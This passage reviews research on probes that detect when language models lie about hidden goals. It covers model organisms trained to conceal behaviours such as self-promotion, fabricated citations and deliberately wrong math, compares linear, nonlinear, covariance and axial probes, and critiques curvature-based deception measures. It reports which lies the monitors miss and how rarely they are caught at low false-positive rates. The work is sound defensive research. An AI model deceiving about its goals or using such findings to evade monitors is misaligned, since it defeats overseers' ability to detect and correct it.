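On language models, the gains from covariance pooling have been smaller. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a news event would be correct. They compared averaging over tokens, a learned weighted average (attention pooling) and covariance pooling. In their main model, covariance probes separated right from wrong forecasts about as well as attention probes but gave more accurate probabilities. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for a probe on the average activation from a nearby layer, so most of what these probes could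 learn about the forecast was already in the average.

### Results on the denials

The FAR.AI researchers trained a new set of probes on each model's activations as it processed the FIBS transcripts. After each denial they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the reply. The final score was the probe's score with "Yes" minus its score with "No". These are the AUROCs for separating lies about a model's own goal from honest denials of other goals:

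| Hidden behavior | Linear | Neural network | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Gets math wrong in English | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
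| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Making the probe nonlinear did not clearly improve detection on its own. The neural network was never more than 0.02 better than the linear probe on the same input, and on one model it was 0.10 worse. If these models had encoded their lies in the magnitude of the last token's activations, the neural network should have done much better than the linear probe.

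Wider input also made little difference overall. The axial probe's median was 0.01 above the linear probe's, though it scored 0.07 higher than the linear probe on one gender model and 0.09 lower on the other. The extra tokens came only from the follow-up question and its one-word reply, so they may have held little new information.

*Telling FIBS* reports an AUROC of 99.5% for the axial probe on matched denials, in which two models deny the same goal and only one has it. The paper doesn't give the other probes' results for this pairing. However, all four probes had AUROCs that round to 1.00 when the researchers compared bird-labs' lies with its own honest denials, so the linear probe might well match the axial one on matched denials too.

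Two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to lying. The two versions of bird-labs provide a better control because their instructions differ by only one line. With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the denials to free customers. The denials to free customers were true, but the probe still separated them from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.745. Its score must therefore depend partly on the topic of the question, or on some trace of the goal that remains when the goal is inactive.

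### The contribution of the training data

The researchers didn't test probes trained on smaller samples of FIBS against the denials, so nobody has measured how much its size contributed to these results. In tests on AI agents with hidden side tasks, probes generally improved with more training data and often outperformed monitors that read only the text.

On the seven models from Cooney and colleagues, the Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, and the axial probe had 0.94. Linear probes that FAR.AI's researchers trained on FIBS, each using one layer and one token, had medians from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. As a rough estimate, the training data and all the other differences between the two methods, such as the questions and the base models, therefore account for at most about 0.11 of the 0.19 gap.

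The rest of the gap comes from the axial probe's design. This seems to conflict with the results in the table, but in this comparison the researchers kept only lies for which the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden goal, left that reasoning in place, and added no follow-up question. The axial probe uses every token of the model's last turn, probably including the reasoning, so it could have detected the goal where the model wrote it down, as could a monitor that reads text.

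### The model's own answer as a linear probe

The researchers also tried a method that needs no training. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and subtracted the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". The method had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the axial probe's.

As with "king" and "queen", such a difference is linear in the final normalised activation, so the method is equivalent to a linear probe on the last layer with weights from the unembedding matrix. On the models that assume the user is a woman or a man, it had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.96, well above those of all four trained probes. The information was linearly readable at the end of the model, so the larger probes' weaker results on these models are not evidence of a nonlinear code. Those probes may have learned a poor direction, or the signal may have been clearer in the last tenth of the layers, which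 they didn't use.

None of these detectors would be reliable in practice. With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the model's own answer caught 39%.

### The model that all four probes missed

All four probes did badly on the model that gets math wrong in English. The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle used all 64 layers and every token, yet its AUROC on the math model was 0.80, its lowest on any of the eight models.

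They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it with no math in the conversation. When they put a math question and the model's deliberately wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports the idea that the information was missing at first, rather than present in a form the probe couldn't read. But the wrong answer also put evidence of the lie into the text, and FIBS had trained the probe to detect that kind of contradiction.

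### Where the larger probes did better

The larger probes had a clearer advantage on held-out FIBS transcripts. In Qwen3.5-397B, single-layer linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 and neural networks 0.956. The covariance and axial probes, which combine layers and tokens, reached 0.997 and 0.998. Nonlinearity added about 0.03, and the covariance and axial probes added about 0.04 more.

The neural network's gain over the linear probe doesn't show that the model uses a magnitude code. A neural network can combine the earlier answer with the "Yes" or "No" itself when the model has not done so, as the nonlinear probe for Othello may have done with its two features. Training settings mattered about as much as nonlinearity. In another model, Kimi K3, the neural network scored 0.917 with the standard settings, below the linear probe's 0.923. With better settings, it scored 0.946. The linear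 probes were still improving at the highest learning rate tried, so their scores could probably be higher.

Wider input also seems to have helped with another kind of false statement that models make about their own reasoning. The researchers found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told it that the answer key gave a different option, and kept the cases in which it argued for that option without mentioning the key. They asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "Yes" as its reply.

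The researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. In Kimi K3 and all but the smallest of the other models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies about a hidden goal, while the linear and neural-network probes never caught more than 42%. The neural-network probe missed most of the lies despite being nonlinear, so the axial probe's advantage probably comes largely from combining tokens and layers. But the axial probe is also more flexible, and the researchers didn't test a linear probe on the same tokens and layers.

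Thresholds account for some of the differences in the share of lies caught. The researchers also tested the probes on answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions, using a language model to judge which answers were false. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. In Kimi K3, the covariance and axial probes caught all the false answers at the threshold from FIBS, but the neural network caught 43% and the linear probe 17%. The linear probe ranked the answers almost perfectly, so it only needed a different threshold.

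### Measuring the path across layers

Manson (2025) argues in *Curved Inference II* that naturally occurring deception may leave no linear signal, and measures the residual stream's path through the layers instead of using a probe. Each layer's attention and feed-forward steps each move the activation to a new point on this path.

Manson calls the length of each move its salience, and measures how sharply the path turns by its curvature:

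κ = √(‖a‖² ‖v‖² − (a · v)²) / ‖v‖³

Here v is the path's velocity and a its acceleration, both estimated from three neighboring points. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight line, so their curvature is 0. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) make a right-angled turn, with a curvature of about 2.8. In both cases each move has length 1. A third measure, surface area, adds up salience and curvature over the whole path, with a constant γ that sets the weight of curvature:

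A′ = (S₁ + γκ₁) + (S₂ + γκ₂) + … + (S_N + γκ_N)

These measures depend on activation size. Doubling every activation doubles the salience and halves the curvature, so whether the surface area rises or falls depends on γ. Manson also measures distance by how much a move would change the logits, so moves in the unembedding's null space, where entropy neurons write, have almost no length.

The experiments used 500 responses from each of two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. The prompts showed an assistant's earlier recommendation and private thoughts, then asked whether the assistant should disclose something about that recommendation. Three language models labeled each response by how open it was and whether it was explanatory, evasive or manipulative. Surface area differed significantly between some of these groups.

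The statistical evidence is fairly weak. In one comparison, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large) was 0.555 using majority labels and 0.048 using only responses that all three labelers agreed on. Manson interprets this as noisy labels having hidden a real effect. But about one test in twenty gives a value below 0.05 by chance, and the study covers two models, five kinds of prompt and several measures, so the lower value could be due to chance. Evasive responses are also worded differently from open ones, which could change the path even if the model did not intend to deceive.

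Manson deliberately used no probes, so the study has no linear baseline and doesn't show that path measures detect anything a linear probe would miss. In *Telling FIBS*, linear probes almost perfectly separated truthful answers from political falsehoods that came from the models' original training. This counts against the idea that only planted deception leaves a linear signal.
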